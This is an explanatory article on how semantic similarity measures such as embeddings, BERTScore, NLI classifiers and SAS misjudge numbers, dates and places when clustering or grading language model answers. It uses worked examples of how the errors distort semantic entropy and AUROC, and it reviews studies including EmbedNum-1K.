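# How semantic similarity measures misjudge numbers, dates and places in model answers

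## How the closeness of two answers is scored

A semantic similarity measure takes two texts and returns a score for how close their meanings are. People who evaluate language models need such measures because a model can word one answer in many ways, and a program that compares strings would count each wording as a separate answer. Suppose someone asks a model ten times what year a bridge opened, and the replies include "1988", "1989" and "nineteen eighty-eight". A human reader would group the first and last and keep "1989" separate, while a string comparison would count three different answers. A similarity measure can do worse by grouping "1988" with "1989" and leaving out "nineteen eighty-eight". That result contains two errors: a false merge, which treats different answers as the same, and a false split, which treats equivalent answers as different.

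Uncertainty estimation relies heavily on these scores. A program samples several answers to one question and treats disagreement among them as a sign that the model may be wrong. Many methods first sort the answers into clusters of equal meaning, so a bad comparison makes the clusters wrong before uncertainty is calculated. Factuality scoring applies the same idea to longer texts. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, describe one such method, SelfCheckGPT, which scores each sentence of an answer by the average probability that other sampled answers contradict it. Automated grading marks a model's answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. Wang and Zhang warn that "semantically similar responses may still differ in crucial details", and a year or a quantity is often such a detail.

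### Same value, nearby value, same value at another granularity

"1988" and "nineteen eighty-eight" are the same value written in two ways. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair, "10 cents" and "$0.10", to explain why answers need to be compared by meaning. "1988" and "1989" are different values that are close together. A close value gets no credit when the question asks for a year, but it may when the question asks for the length of a river. The tolerance is the largest difference at which two values still count as the same answer. It depends on the question, so the two answers alone are not enough to determine it.

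Granularity is the level of detail of an answer, such as a year against a full date or a country against a city. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered sometimes "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Their program put these answers in separate clusters and rated the model as uncertain. The researchers think the difference probably did not matter for that question, though it would have for another.

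| Relation | Number | Date | Place | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same value, other form | "20" and "twenty" | "1988" and "nineteen eighty-eight" | "UK" and "United Kingdom" | Yes |
| Nearby value | "20" and "21" | "1988" and "1989" | "Oakland" and "San Francisco" | Only within a tolerance |
| Same value, other granularity | "1,204" and "about 1,200" | "1 October 1998" and "1998" | "Paris" and "France" | Depends on the question |

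A single score cannot show which of these relations holds between two answers. A pair from any row of the table could have a similarity of 0.9, and a cut-off of 0.85 would accept all such pairs.

### What the measures compute, and what their training rewarded

A text embedding is a vector, a list of numbers that a model computes for a text so that programs can compare it with other texts. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) ran each sentence separately through BERT, a pretrained language model, and averaged the output vectors into one embedding. They then trained the network further on 570,000 sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset and 430,000 from the MultiNLI dataset, each labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. In another version,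 they trained the network so that the cosine similarity of two sentences would match human ratings of their similarity.

Those ratings matter here, because they define what a high cosine is supposed to mean. Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017), in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, set out the scale, which runs from 0 for no overlap in meaning to 5 for equivalence. A 4 means that unimportant details differ. A 3 means that the sentences are "roughly equivalent" although important information differs or is missing, and a 1 means that they merely share a topic. By that wording, two sentences that agree in everything except a year would probably get about a 3, in the upper half of the scale. An embedding model that gives such a pair a fairly high cosine is reproducing its training target. (Whether the vector retains enough of a number to separate 1988 from 1989 is a further question, which a test named EmbedNum-1K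 addresses.)

Differences in number format or date precision are rated at or near the top of the same scale. *C-STS* (2023) is a variant in which annotators rate similarity with respect to a stated condition. Its guidelines give "3" and "three" the full 5 when the condition is the number of people. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) includes a pair rated 4 in which one sentence says "May 2010" and the other "May 7th" of that year, although the two also differ in whether the troops invaded or only attempted to.

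*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) splits each answer into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token an embedding that depends on the words around it. For each token in the reference answer, the program finds the most similar token in the candidate answer, and the average similarity of these matches is the recall R. The same search starting from the candidate gives the precision P, and the score is F = 2PR / (P + R). The underlying model learned mostly by predicting masked words in ordinary text, and nobody tuned it for judging answers. Since "1988" and "1989" fit the same gap in most sentences, their embeddings are probably close.

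Averaging adds to the problem. If nine of a reference's ten tokens match perfectly and the tenth, the year, has a similarity of 0 to everything in the candidate, recall is still 0.9. Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting that counts rare tokens more heavily, which would help with an unusual year. They also observed that scores fall in a narrow band, and they suggest rescaling against the average score of randomly paired sentences, which makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change how answers rank. A grader built on BERTScore also needs a threshold. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) describes the usual rule, which marks an answer right only if its score reaches the threshold. In a full-sentence answer, the words that repeat the question can raise the score past the threshold even if the year is wrong.

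A cross-encoder takes both texts as one input and outputs one score for the pair. The network can relate each word of one text directly to each word of the other, so a changed year can affect the score more directly than it can through two separate embeddings. When Reimers and Gurevych tested similarity between arguments on topics absent from training, the rank correlation with human ratings was about 0.57 for a BERT cross-encoder and 0.51 for their embeddings. But people commonly train cross-encoders on the same 0-to-5 ratings, which give a pair that differs only in a year the same middling target as before. Cross-encoders are also slow on large collections. Comparing every pair among 10,000 sentences takes 49,995,000 runs of the network, which Reimers and Gurevych put at about 65 hours, against about 5 seconds to compute the embeddings. Ten sampled answers to a single question make only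 45 pairs, so comparing them takes little time.

Natural language inference (NLI) means classifying whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The classifier is usually a cross-encoder with three outputs. Entailment has a direction. For example, "The bridge opened on 3 May 1988" entails "The bridge opened in 1988", but the second sentence does not entail the first. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) therefore counted two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other, a rule called bidirectional entailment. They used a DeBERTa-large classifier trained on MultiNLI and placed the question before each answer. Without the question, a one-word answer such as "Paris" makes no claim, so it can't entail another answer.

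In principle, this rule suits numbers and dates better than cosine similarity does. "1988" and "1989" contradict each other as answers to the same question, and "20" and "twenty" entail each other. By design, the rule counts a full date and a bare year as different answers, as in the BSkyB case. For checking biographies, Farquhar and colleagues loosened the rule so that two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. Under the loose rule, "1998" and "1 October 1998" match, and so do "France" and "Paris" as answers to where someone was born, which may or may not be what the evaluator wants. Both versions work only if the classifier outputs the right label, and training on general sentence pairs does not guarantee that for quantities.

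An evaluator can also prompt a large language model to compare the answers. In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers and asked for one of the three NLI labels.

### From pairwise scores to one uncertainty score

An uncertainty method of this kind has two parts. The comparison function scores every pair of answers to fill a matrix S, and the aggregator F turns the matrix into one number, U = F(S). *Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models through Multi-Dimensional Responses* (2025) describes the same two stages. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue that researchers have designed ever more elaborate aggregators while borrowing comparison functions built for other purposes. Sentence encoders are trained to measure overall similarity, usually without access to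 the question. NLI classifiers are trained to detect directional entailment between well-formed, human-written sentences. Neither is trained to judge whether two replies give the same answer to a particular question. Earlier work had found that swapping one ready-made comparison function for another changes little. Hoche and colleagues interpret this as a sign that all the candidates are unsuitable, though it could also mean that the choice is unimportant.

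The best-known aggregator is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced. Its discrete version, from Farquhar and colleagues, needs nothing but the text of the answers:

1. Sample M answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Open a first cluster with the first answer.
3. Take the next answer and compare it with the first member of each existing cluster, in both directions and with the question as context.
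4. If both directions come out as entailment, add the answer to that cluster. If no cluster fits, open a new one.
5. When every answer has a cluster, divide the size of each cluster by M to get its share p.
6. Compute H = −Σ p log p over the clusters.

With natural logarithms, H is measured in nats. It is 0 when all answers share one cluster, and for ten answers it reaches its maximum of 2.30 when each has its own cluster. The original version weights answers by the probability that the model assigned to them. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate it with "Paris" at 0.5, "It's Paris" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if the three answers are counted separately and 0.33 if the two Paris answers share a cluster. Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete version performs about as well.

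Step 3 takes a shortcut by comparing each answer only with a cluster's first member. This is safe if equivalence is transitive, meaning that whenever A matches B and B matches C, A also matches C. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier is not strictly transitive and that the order of comparison may affect the clusters, though they saw no noticeable trouble in practice. Nearby values could cause trouble if, for example, a comparison function matched years one apart but not two apart. Answers arriving in the order 1989, 1988, 1990 would then all join one cluster, but in the order 1988, 1989, 1990, the last would get its own.

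Kuhn and colleagues checked the classifier against 300 hand-labelled samples from each of two question sets. It agreed with the human labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and about 95% of the time on CoQA (conversational questions about a passage). *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared clusters from a prompted language model, an NLI classifier and embeddings with a human rater's clusters and reports pairwise agreement of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. A method can reach these averages and still do very poorly on one type of answer. If one sample in fifteen compared two different years, a classifier could get every one of those wrong and still be right 93% of the time.

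Some methods don't group answers into clusters. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) argues that bidirectional entailment is too strict, since it can separate two correct descriptions of heating ice that present the steps in a different order. It proposes basing the score on the average pairwise cosine similarity instead. Wang and Zhang write the resulting uncertainty as 1 minus that average. *Kernel Language Entropy*, by Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, also uses graded similarities. It arranges them in a matrix whose diagonal sums to 1, takes the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues, and proves that semantic entropy is the special case in which similarity is all or nothing. With graded similarities, partial similarity lowers the uncertainty, which makes sense for "apple" and "granny smith" but not for two conflicting years.

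### What a wrong comparison does to the score

Suppose that of the ten answers about the bridge, five give 1988, three give 1989 and two give 1990. The correct entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03 nats, a clear sign that the model is unsure. If the comparison function merges all three years into one cluster, the entropy is 0, the same as for a model that gave one year ten times. If it merges only 1988 with 1989, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy is 0.50 nats.

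The opposite error makes a consistent model look uncertain. Ten answers, five of them "20" and five "twenty", should have an entropy of 0. If the comparison function splits them, each group has a share of 0.5 and the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. That is higher than the entropy of the partly merged years, even though all ten answers give the same number. If a system withholds answers above some level of uncertainty, a false split makes it withhold a good answer, while a false merge makes it release a guess that looks confident.

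Averaging cosines has the same problem. The ten bridge answers form 45 pairs, and 31 of them name different years. If different years had a cosine of 0 and equal years a cosine of 1, the uncertainty would be 31/45, or 0.69. If different years instead had a cosine of 0.95, it would be 0.03.

The two errors can also cancel out. Suppose the answers are "1988" twice, "nineteen eighty-eight" three times, "1989" three times and "1990" twice. The correct clusters again have five, three and two members. A comparison function that joins "1988" to "1989" but keeps the spelled-out year separate also produces clusters of five, three and two, with the same entropy of 1.03. Because the entropy is correct, nobody could tell from it that the clusters are wrong.

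Researchers judge an uncertainty score by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and chance is 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues define AUROC correctly, but Kuhn and colleagues mistakenly describe the correct answer as the more uncertain one. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning, across 30 combinations of model and task.

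Clustering errors directly affect the AUROC. In an example with four questions, the model gets two wrong, and its answers to each are spread over three years in the proportions 5/3/2. It gets the other two right, with its answers to each split evenly between "20" and "twenty". With correct comparisons, the entropy is 1.03 for each question it gets wrong and 0 for each it gets right, so the AUROC is 1. If the comparison function falsely merges all the answers to one question the model got wrong, and falsely separates "20" from "twenty" on one it got right, the AUROC falls to 0.625, counting a tie as half. If it makes these errors on all four questions, every right answer looks less certain than every wrong one, and the AUROC is 0.

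AUROC also requires each answer to be marked right or wrong, which takes a second comparison, with the reference answer. The strictest rule is exact match, which accepts an answer only if its string equals the reference. Kuhn and colleagues mainly used a looser rule based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. On TriviaQA, the model's accuracy was 39.4% under exact match and 50.6% under the looser rule, but the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.828 under both. On CoQA, where answers vary more in form, exact match lowered the AUROC from 0.767 to 0.675. For their sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues used an LLM grader, a language model prompted to decide whether an answer is correct. Liang and colleagues complain that papers often leave the marking rule implicit and then compare results obtained under different rules.

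The grader and the clustering can both make the same mistake with numbers and dates. If the grader accepts "1989" when the reference answer is "1988", and the clustering puts those two years in the same cluster, the evaluation records a correct answer with low uncertainty. This raises the AUROC even though both judgements are wrong.

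## Semantic Answer Similarity on numbers, dates and places

Semantic Answer Similarity (SAS) is a cross-encoder score for marking a model's answer against a reference answer. *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (Risch, Möller and colleagues, 2021) proposed it because exact match and word overlap give no credit to a correct answer in different words. The network is RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, further trained on the 0-to-5 similarity ratings described above, and it outputs a score between 0 and 1. Its input does not include the question, so the score cannot reflect whether the question called for a year or a full date.

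In the paper's opening example, the question is how many plant species live in the Amazon region, the reference answer is "40,000", and the system answers "tens of thousands". Exact match gives 0, SAS gives 0.55, and the human judgement is 0.50. SAS is close to the human judgement here, but a single pair can't show whether the network compared the two quantities or only recognised two expressions for a large number. Risch and colleagues suggested collecting the pairs on which SAS and people disagree and looking for common types of error. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus (2022) did this in *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics*, an early study that lists numbers, dates and spatial answers among the recurring errors.

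### The answer pairs and their labels

Both papers use answer pairs from three datasets. SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia passages, GermanQuAD is its German counterpart, and NQ-open consists of real Google queries without a passage. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus removed duplicates from all three. They also dropped NQ-open pairs with vague questions, wrong reference answers or several correct answers. This cut the NQ-open set from 3,658 pairs to 3,559.

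| Dataset | Pairs | Pairs with no word in common | Label 0 | Label 1 | Label 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 939 | 565 | 56.7% | 30.7% | 12.7% |
| GermanQuAD | 423 | 124 | 27.3% | 51.5% | 21.1% |
| NQ-open | 3,559 | 3,030 | 71.7% | 16.6% | 11.7% |

On SQuAD and GermanQuAD, label 2 means that two answers have the same meaning, label 1 means that they are similar but one is less detailed and follows from the other, and label 0 means that they are completely dissimilar. By these definitions, "1998" and "1 October 1998" should get a 1, and "1988" and "1989" should get a 0. The ratings used to train SAS are probably more lenient towards a wrong year.

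The NQ-open labels measure correctness rather than similarity. Annotators in an earlier competition judged whether a system's prediction was definitely correct, possibly correct or definitely incorrect. Two answers can both be correct without being similar, for example when a question asks who won the last FIFA World Cup without specifying the men's or the women's.

Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus measure agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which takes two answer pairs at a time and checks whether the score and the labels put them in the same order. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation, SAS reaches 61 on SQuAD pairs that share a word and 29 on those that share none. On NQ-open the figures are 51 and 16. Pairs such as "20" and "twenty" or "1988" and "1989" share no word, so they fall in the group where agreement is weakest. Human annotators don't agree perfectly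 on this group either, and Risch and colleagues measured a correlation of 48 between two of them on the SQuAD pairs with no shared word.

### Sorting the errors

On SQuAD, Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus found only 16 pairs on which SAS and the label strongly conflict. Seven have a score above 0.5 and a label of 0. The answers in these seven either share some text or could often appear in the same context, which would also be true of two neighbouring years. The other nine have a score below 0.25 and a label of 2. Three of these are "spatial translations", probably place names in two languages, and one seems to be a labelling mistake. Three pairs out of 939 show that the error occurs, but are far too few to estimate how often.

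The researchers took NQ-open answers that people had marked correct but SAS had scored near zero, and used the original questions and Google searches to work out why. This sample can contain only correct answers that SAS scored too low. If SAS had given "1989" a high score against "1988", the pair would have been left out. The largest group of errors involved names, a category that includes place names, synonyms and different expressions for one person. The thirteen categories also include acronyms, aliases, medical terms, different levels of precision, wrong reference answers and "spatial", but none is specifically for numbers or dates. The only year among the examples appears under "imprecise question". The query is just "b-25 bomber accidentally flew into the empire state building", the reference answer is the bomber's name, and the prediction is "1945".

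Their spatial category covers answers that require an understanding of "space, location, or proximity". Their example compares the reference answer "Marlow in Buckinghamshire" with the prediction "bray studios". Bray Studios is a film studio in the neighbouring county of Berkshire, several miles from Marlow, so the answers name different places. Someone who asked where a film was made might accept either, but a low score is defensible for a program that sees only the two phrases. To do better, the program would need the question and some geographic knowledge, such as how far apart two places are and whether one contains the other. A geographic database can supply those facts, but a general similarity rating cannot.

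Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus observe that SAS and a trained version of BERTScore diverge from the labels on pairs that contain an amount, a date or a year. They say only the exact value should count as similar, "not a unit more or less". They don't count these errors or give an example of a date. On GermanQuAD, they also mention trouble with numbers and with calculations expressed in words.

### "11" and "eleven"

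The clearest number error in the paper depends on the order of the answers. SAS gives 0.09 when "11" comes first and "eleven" second, but 0.89 when "eleven" comes first. A cross-encoder reads both answers as one sequence, so swapping them changes the input and can change the score. The formulas for cosine similarity and BERTScore's F give the same result in either order.

With a threshold of 0.5, a grader would accept or reject the same answer depending on whether the reference comes first or second. The two scores average 0.49, so averaging them would still reject the answer. Taking the higher score would accept it, but would also raise the scores of some wrong answers. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus report the effect for this pair alone, so their paper doesn't show how common it is. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature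 Scaling* (2026) reports the same failure to match digits with words in NLI classifiers.

### Taking the numbers out

If numbers caused much of the disagreement between SAS and people, SAS should do better on a dataset without them. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus tested this by removing every NQ-open pair whose reference answer contains a number. They report that 28% of the data contains numbers. The table gives Kendall correlations with the human labels, on the same scale as before.

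| Measure | No shared word: all pairs | No shared word: numbers removed | Shared word: all pairs | Shared word: numbers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERTScore | 10.9 | 13.5 | 7.1 | 22.6 |
| BERTScore trained on similarity ratings | 14.4 | 14.0 | 29.8 | 25.9 |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | 13.3 | 13.1 | 29.9 | 25.8 |
| SAS | 11.3 | 9.7 | 41.3 | 35.1 |

Plain BERTScore's correlation rose from 7.1 to 22.6 on pairs with a shared word. This fits the suspicion that its token embeddings place different numbers close together. SAS and the other two measures trained on similarity ratings got worse on pairs both with and without a shared word. On SQuAD, where 13% of the data contain numbers, removing them barely affected SAS. Its correlation went from 60.5 to 60.8 with a shared word and from 27.6 to 28.4 without one.

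So numbers don't explain SAS's errors in general, but SAS may still grade numbers badly. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus note that when an NQ-open question called for a number, the label was very often 0. If SAS gives most of those wrong predictions a low score, it agrees with their labels, and removing them lowers the correlation even if SAS also rejects every "eleven" that should match "11". The paper doesn't report a correlation for the number pairs alone, which would have been more informative.

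The labels are a further problem. The researchers call the NQ-open labels "not entirely reliable", especially the zeros, which most number pairs have. They also seem to have run this test before cleaning the data, because SAS's starting value of 41.3 is close to the 42 that Risch and colleagues reported for the original labels, and well below the 51 that SAS reached after the cleaning. The cleaning raised the correlation by about nine points, more than the six points lost by removing numbers. Some of that gain follows from the cleaning method, because the researchers corrected labels that differed sharply from the SAS scores, which brought the labels closer to SAS.

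The group with a shared word is also small, with 540 pairs before cleaning. If 28% of those contained numbers, the change from 41.3 to 35.1 came from removing about 150 pairs. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

### Training on number pairs

Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus then tried to teach the networks about numbers directly. They built a dataset that pairs digits with the corresponding words, in both orders, with the label 1 to address the false split. The dataset also pairs neighbouring numbers, such as 11 with 10 or 12, with the label 0 to address the false merge.

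Training on this dataset left the embedding model's performance unchanged or made it worse. The cross-encoder improved, but not significantly. When the cross-encoder's own scores replaced the hand-made labels, the embedding model did slightly less badly. Those scores were questionable as labels, since SAS itself gives "11" and "eleven" a score of 0.09. A similar procedure had worked a little better for names. Training on about 40,000 pairs of names of American public figures raised the embedding model's correlation on NQ-open pairs without a shared word from 17 to 20.

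The failure is weak evidence that such training cannot work. The paper does not give the size of the number dataset or a score on unseen number pairs. The networks may have learned to match digits with words without much effect on the overall correlation, because few answers in an ordinary question set depend on such a match. Researchers have since had more success with an encoder trained to recognise when two answers state the same fact.

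All the networks in these tests date from 2021 or earlier, so the figures are poor estimates for current encoders. The name SAS now also covers other models. Risch and colleagues developed the score at deepset, which still offers it in Haystack, its software for building question-answering systems. Users can choose a cross-encoder or an embedding model. The default is an embedding model, paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet-base-v2, which cannot produce the order effect.

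### Later work on answer equivalence

Showing the network the question and training it on real answers would seem to fix much of this. For *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) collected 23,260 human ratings of SQuAD answers and trained a BERT classifier, BEM, on part of them. BEM takes the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer as input. Its output matched the human ratings on 89.7% of test pairs, against 70.3% for BERTScore. The raters were also consistent with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement).

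BEM deliberately treats the reference and the candidate differently, because a candidate may add relevant detail to the reference but may not leave any out. This justifies making order matter for "1998" and "1 October 1998", but not for "11" and "eleven", which contain the same information. When Bulian and colleagues made BEM symmetric, its accuracy fell to 84.6%. They also list units, approximate quantities and spelled-out numbers among the frequent problems of word-overlap scores, with "50–140 cm" and "0.5–1.4 m" as an example, but report no separate accuracy for BEM on such answers.

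BEM still misjudged nearby values on unfamiliar questions. In *CFMatch*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) ran it on 1,688 answers to questions from ROPES, a dataset about causes and effects, and it disagreed with human judgements on 702 of them. It was far less accurate than on SQuAD, though ROPES is a hard test for such a classifier because the wrong answer is often the obvious alternative to the right one. The most frequent errors involved different answers that are probably close in embedding space. For example, BEM accepted "Wednesday" for "Thursday" and "more" for "less".

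Differences in form and granularity were easier to judge. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) checked 1,490 answers to NQ-open questions by hand in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* and found that exact match had wrongly rejected 493 of them. Differences in the granularity of dates and places accounted for 15.0% of these rejections. Faulty questions or reference answers accounted for another 14%, which supports the complaint about the dataset's labels. BEM reduced the wrongful rejections to 217 and a GPT-4 grader reduced them to 137. Both resolved most of the cases that involved numbers or granularity.

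Part of that success depends on a generous standard. Kamalloo and colleagues accept "1960" where the reference is "July 4, 1960", and they count "about 3.99 degrees" and "3.97 degrees" as equivalent. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) borrows stricter rules from quiz competitions and requires exact dates and numbers unless the question asks for an approximation. Its classifier predicts the question type and the applicable rule, then uses them to apply a stricter match to a date than to a person's name. Under these rules, "2021" is wrong if the reference is "Jan 20, 2021", and GPT-4 is wrong to accept "2018" for "March 25, 2018". Li, Mondal and colleagues also found that GPT-4 treated "Western Europe" as equivalent to "Central Germany", which is harder to defend under either standard.

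Judging whether two dates match sometimes requires information that neither answer contains. Bulian and colleagues point out that "February 2022" and "4 months ago" are equivalent answers to a question about the last Olympics only if someone asks it in June 2022.

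## Numbers in text embeddings: the EmbedNum-1K test

An embedding model turns each answer into a vector before a program compares the answers, so the program can distinguish "1988" from "1989" only if the two numbers make the vectors different enough. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models for such differences. Each of the 1,000 items in their test set, EmbedNum-1K, has a question and two answers that differ only in a number.

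Earlier researchers had studied word embeddings, which give each word its own vector. In *Exploring Numeracy in Word Embeddings* (2019), Naik, Ravichander and colleagues tested whether these vectors capture magnitude (3 is less than 4) and numeration (3 is the same as "three"). Most models captured magnitude approximately, but Naik and colleagues judged them inadequate for representing the mathematical meaning of numbers. Numbers are harder to capture in a text embedding, because one vector represents a whole sentence and the number is a small part of it.

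### How the test works

Deng and colleagues started from BULL, a collection of 4,966 financial questions paired with database queries. They kept the questions whose query contained a greater-than or less-than sign, exactly one number and no time field, which left 545. The language model DeepSeek-V3.1 then wrote a reversed version of each question by changing "above" to "below" or the reverse. The researchers drew 1,000 questions from the combined pool, balanced between the two directions.

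DeepSeek also wrote the answers. For "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?", the right answer gives a stock a ratio of 220 and the wrong answer gives it 180. The embedding model under test computes a vector for the question and one for each answer. An item counts as correct if the right answer has the higher cosine similarity with the question, so random guessing would score about 50%.

Five of the models are encoders from the BERT family, such as RoBERTa and MPNet. Six are larger models adapted from language models, including Qwen3-Embedding-8B and NV-Embed-v2. The other two, Fin-E5 and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, are commercial. Fin-E5 is a version of e5-mistral-7b-instruct with further training on financial text. Every model was tested on 18 versions of the test, each with its own number format.

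| Format | Examples | Average accuracy of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Integers from 1 to 999 | 235 | 51.9% |
| Integers with one to four digits | 8; 77; 719; 3035 | 55.9%; 52.5%; 50.6%; 50.0% |
| One to four decimal places | 8.3; 8.67; 8.868; 8.7713 | 51.5%; 51.1%; 51.1%; 50.8% |
| One digit, scaled down | 0.8; 0.08; 0.008 | 61.6%; 58.3%; 56.3% |
| One digit, scaled up | 80; 800; 8000 | 54.9%; 51.9%; 50.5% |
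| Percentages | "8 percentage"; 8% | 60.6%; 59.7% |
| Integers with a comma | 3,035 | 50.5% |

Average accuracy was 54% overall, 56% for LLM-based models and 51% for encoders. With 1,000 items, guessing usually gives between 47% and 53%, so most encoder scores are indistinguishable from chance. The best encoder result in any format was 55.2%, while NV-Embed-v2 reached 74.2% on numbers such as 0.8. On four-digit integers, the format of most years, no model exceeded 52.3%. The published version of the paper, by Deng, Duan and colleagues (2026), adds runs with 10 and 100 candidate answers per question, in which even the best models scored only slightly above chance.

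The published version also gives separate figures for "above" and "below" questions. The model gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct got 67% of the "above" questions and 35% of the "below" questions right, which means it ranked the larger number first in 67% of "above" questions and 65% of "below" questions. Eleven of the 13 models lean towards the larger number. Deng and colleagues conclude that embeddings handle "above" questions better, but a fixed leaning towards large numbers would also explain why accuracy on "below" questions drops under 50%. The vectors of these models change with the size of the number, but barely change with whether the question contains "above" or "below".

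This limits what EmbedNum-1K can show about comparing answers. The answers 220 and 180 are equally far from the threshold of 200, so an embedding that placed every number at its exact position on a line would still score 50%, unless the word "above" shifted the question's vector towards larger values. Clustering sampled answers is easier because it only requires distinguishing 220 from 180, so a low score is weak evidence that an embedding causes false merges. The items are also synthetic, come from one field and contain no dates.

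### Sentences that differ only in a number

Deng and colleagues took a sentence about the size of a man's shareholding, filled in every integer from 1 to 1,000, and used Qwen3-Embedding-8B to compute the cosine similarity between versions with consecutive numbers. The cosines clustered near 1, whereas the numbers alone gave lower and more scattered values. With any usual cut-off, shareholdings of 500 and 501 would count as the same answer.

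Two sentences with different numbers can have a cosine near 1 even when their vectors still encode the numbers. Banerjee and Usbeck (2026), in *MOLDCAST*, tested the embedding model bge-base on pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after a factual edit, which changed a number in 61% of the test queries. They paraphrased each sentence by translating it into German and back, kept only paraphrases that preserved all numbers, and compared each paraphrase with both sentences of the pair. The sentence with the wrong fact had the higher cosine in 1.2% of 3,932 queries. Even if all of those errors involved numbers, bge-base would have ranked the right number first in about 98% of the queries where a number changed.

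The ranking worked because the two sentences in a pair had nearly the same wording. When the wording also varies, its effect on the score can easily outweigh that of the number. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined a working agent system's filter for rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. The filter flagged a rewrite if its cosine similarity with the original fell below 0.60. All 56 meaning-changing rewrites scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, so the filter caught none of them.

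Changed quantities and units were among the worst cases. The AUROC, here the probability that a rewrite with a changed quantity scores lower than a faithful one, was 0.160 on one set of texts and 0.067 on another. Both figures are far below chance because a faithful rewrite replaces many words, while changing a quantity replaces only one or two. The exact values are unreliable because the sets had only 5 and 10 faithful rewrites. For the same reason that the scores fell below chance, a grader could score a wrong number in the reference's wording higher than the right number in new wording.

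Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, compared short phrases such as "5 meters" and "8 meters" without a surrounding sentence. They tested whether cosine similarity falls as the difference in length, weight, volume or duration grows. On a scale where 100 is perfect rank agreement and 0 is none, 24 embedding models averaged 35.8 and the best reached 50.3. The default model for SAS in Haystack, paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet-base-v2, came second to last with 25.8. Size made little difference among the Qwen3-Embedding models, whose 0.6-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions scored 38.4, 39.5 and 37.2.

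In both models that Opitz and Michail discuss in detail, "2.5 meters" is closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". To find out why, they compared the embeddings of 100 random numbers. In 19 of the 24 models, similarity correlated more strongly with shared characters or tokens than with numerical closeness. For Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, the correlation was 47.6 with shared characters and 11.7 with numerical closeness. If years behave the same way, "1988" and "1989" have similar embeddings mainly because they share three digits, and "1999" and "2000" may have quite different ones.

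Embedding models can also rate equal quantities as dissimilar. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B rates "nine liters" as dissimilar to every volume written in digits, including "9 liters". It gives "one" a high similarity to "1", but also to "0". The older all-mpnet-base-v2 matches most of the spelled-out numbers to digits better. Neither model reliably gives high similarity to equal amounts in different units, such as 1 meter and 100 centimeters.

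### Why the number gets lost

The vector might simply not contain the number. Deng and colleagues tested this by training a linear regression to recover the number from an answer's embedding. They trained it on 70% of the answers, tested it on the rest, and concluded that numbers are easier to recover from encoders than from LLM-based models. Their own figures point the other way. They report adjusted R², which corrects the share of variation that a regression explains (R²) for the number of inputs:

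adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

Here n is the number of test items, about 300, and p is the length of the vector, between 384 and 4,096. The denominator is negative, so the adjusted figure exceeds 1 and grows as the fit gets worse. MiniLM's 4.98, the highest value in the paper, corresponds to an ordinary R² of about −0.13, a worse fit than always guessing the average. Several LLM-based models score 1.01, which corresponds to an ordinary R² of roughly 0.8 to 0.9.

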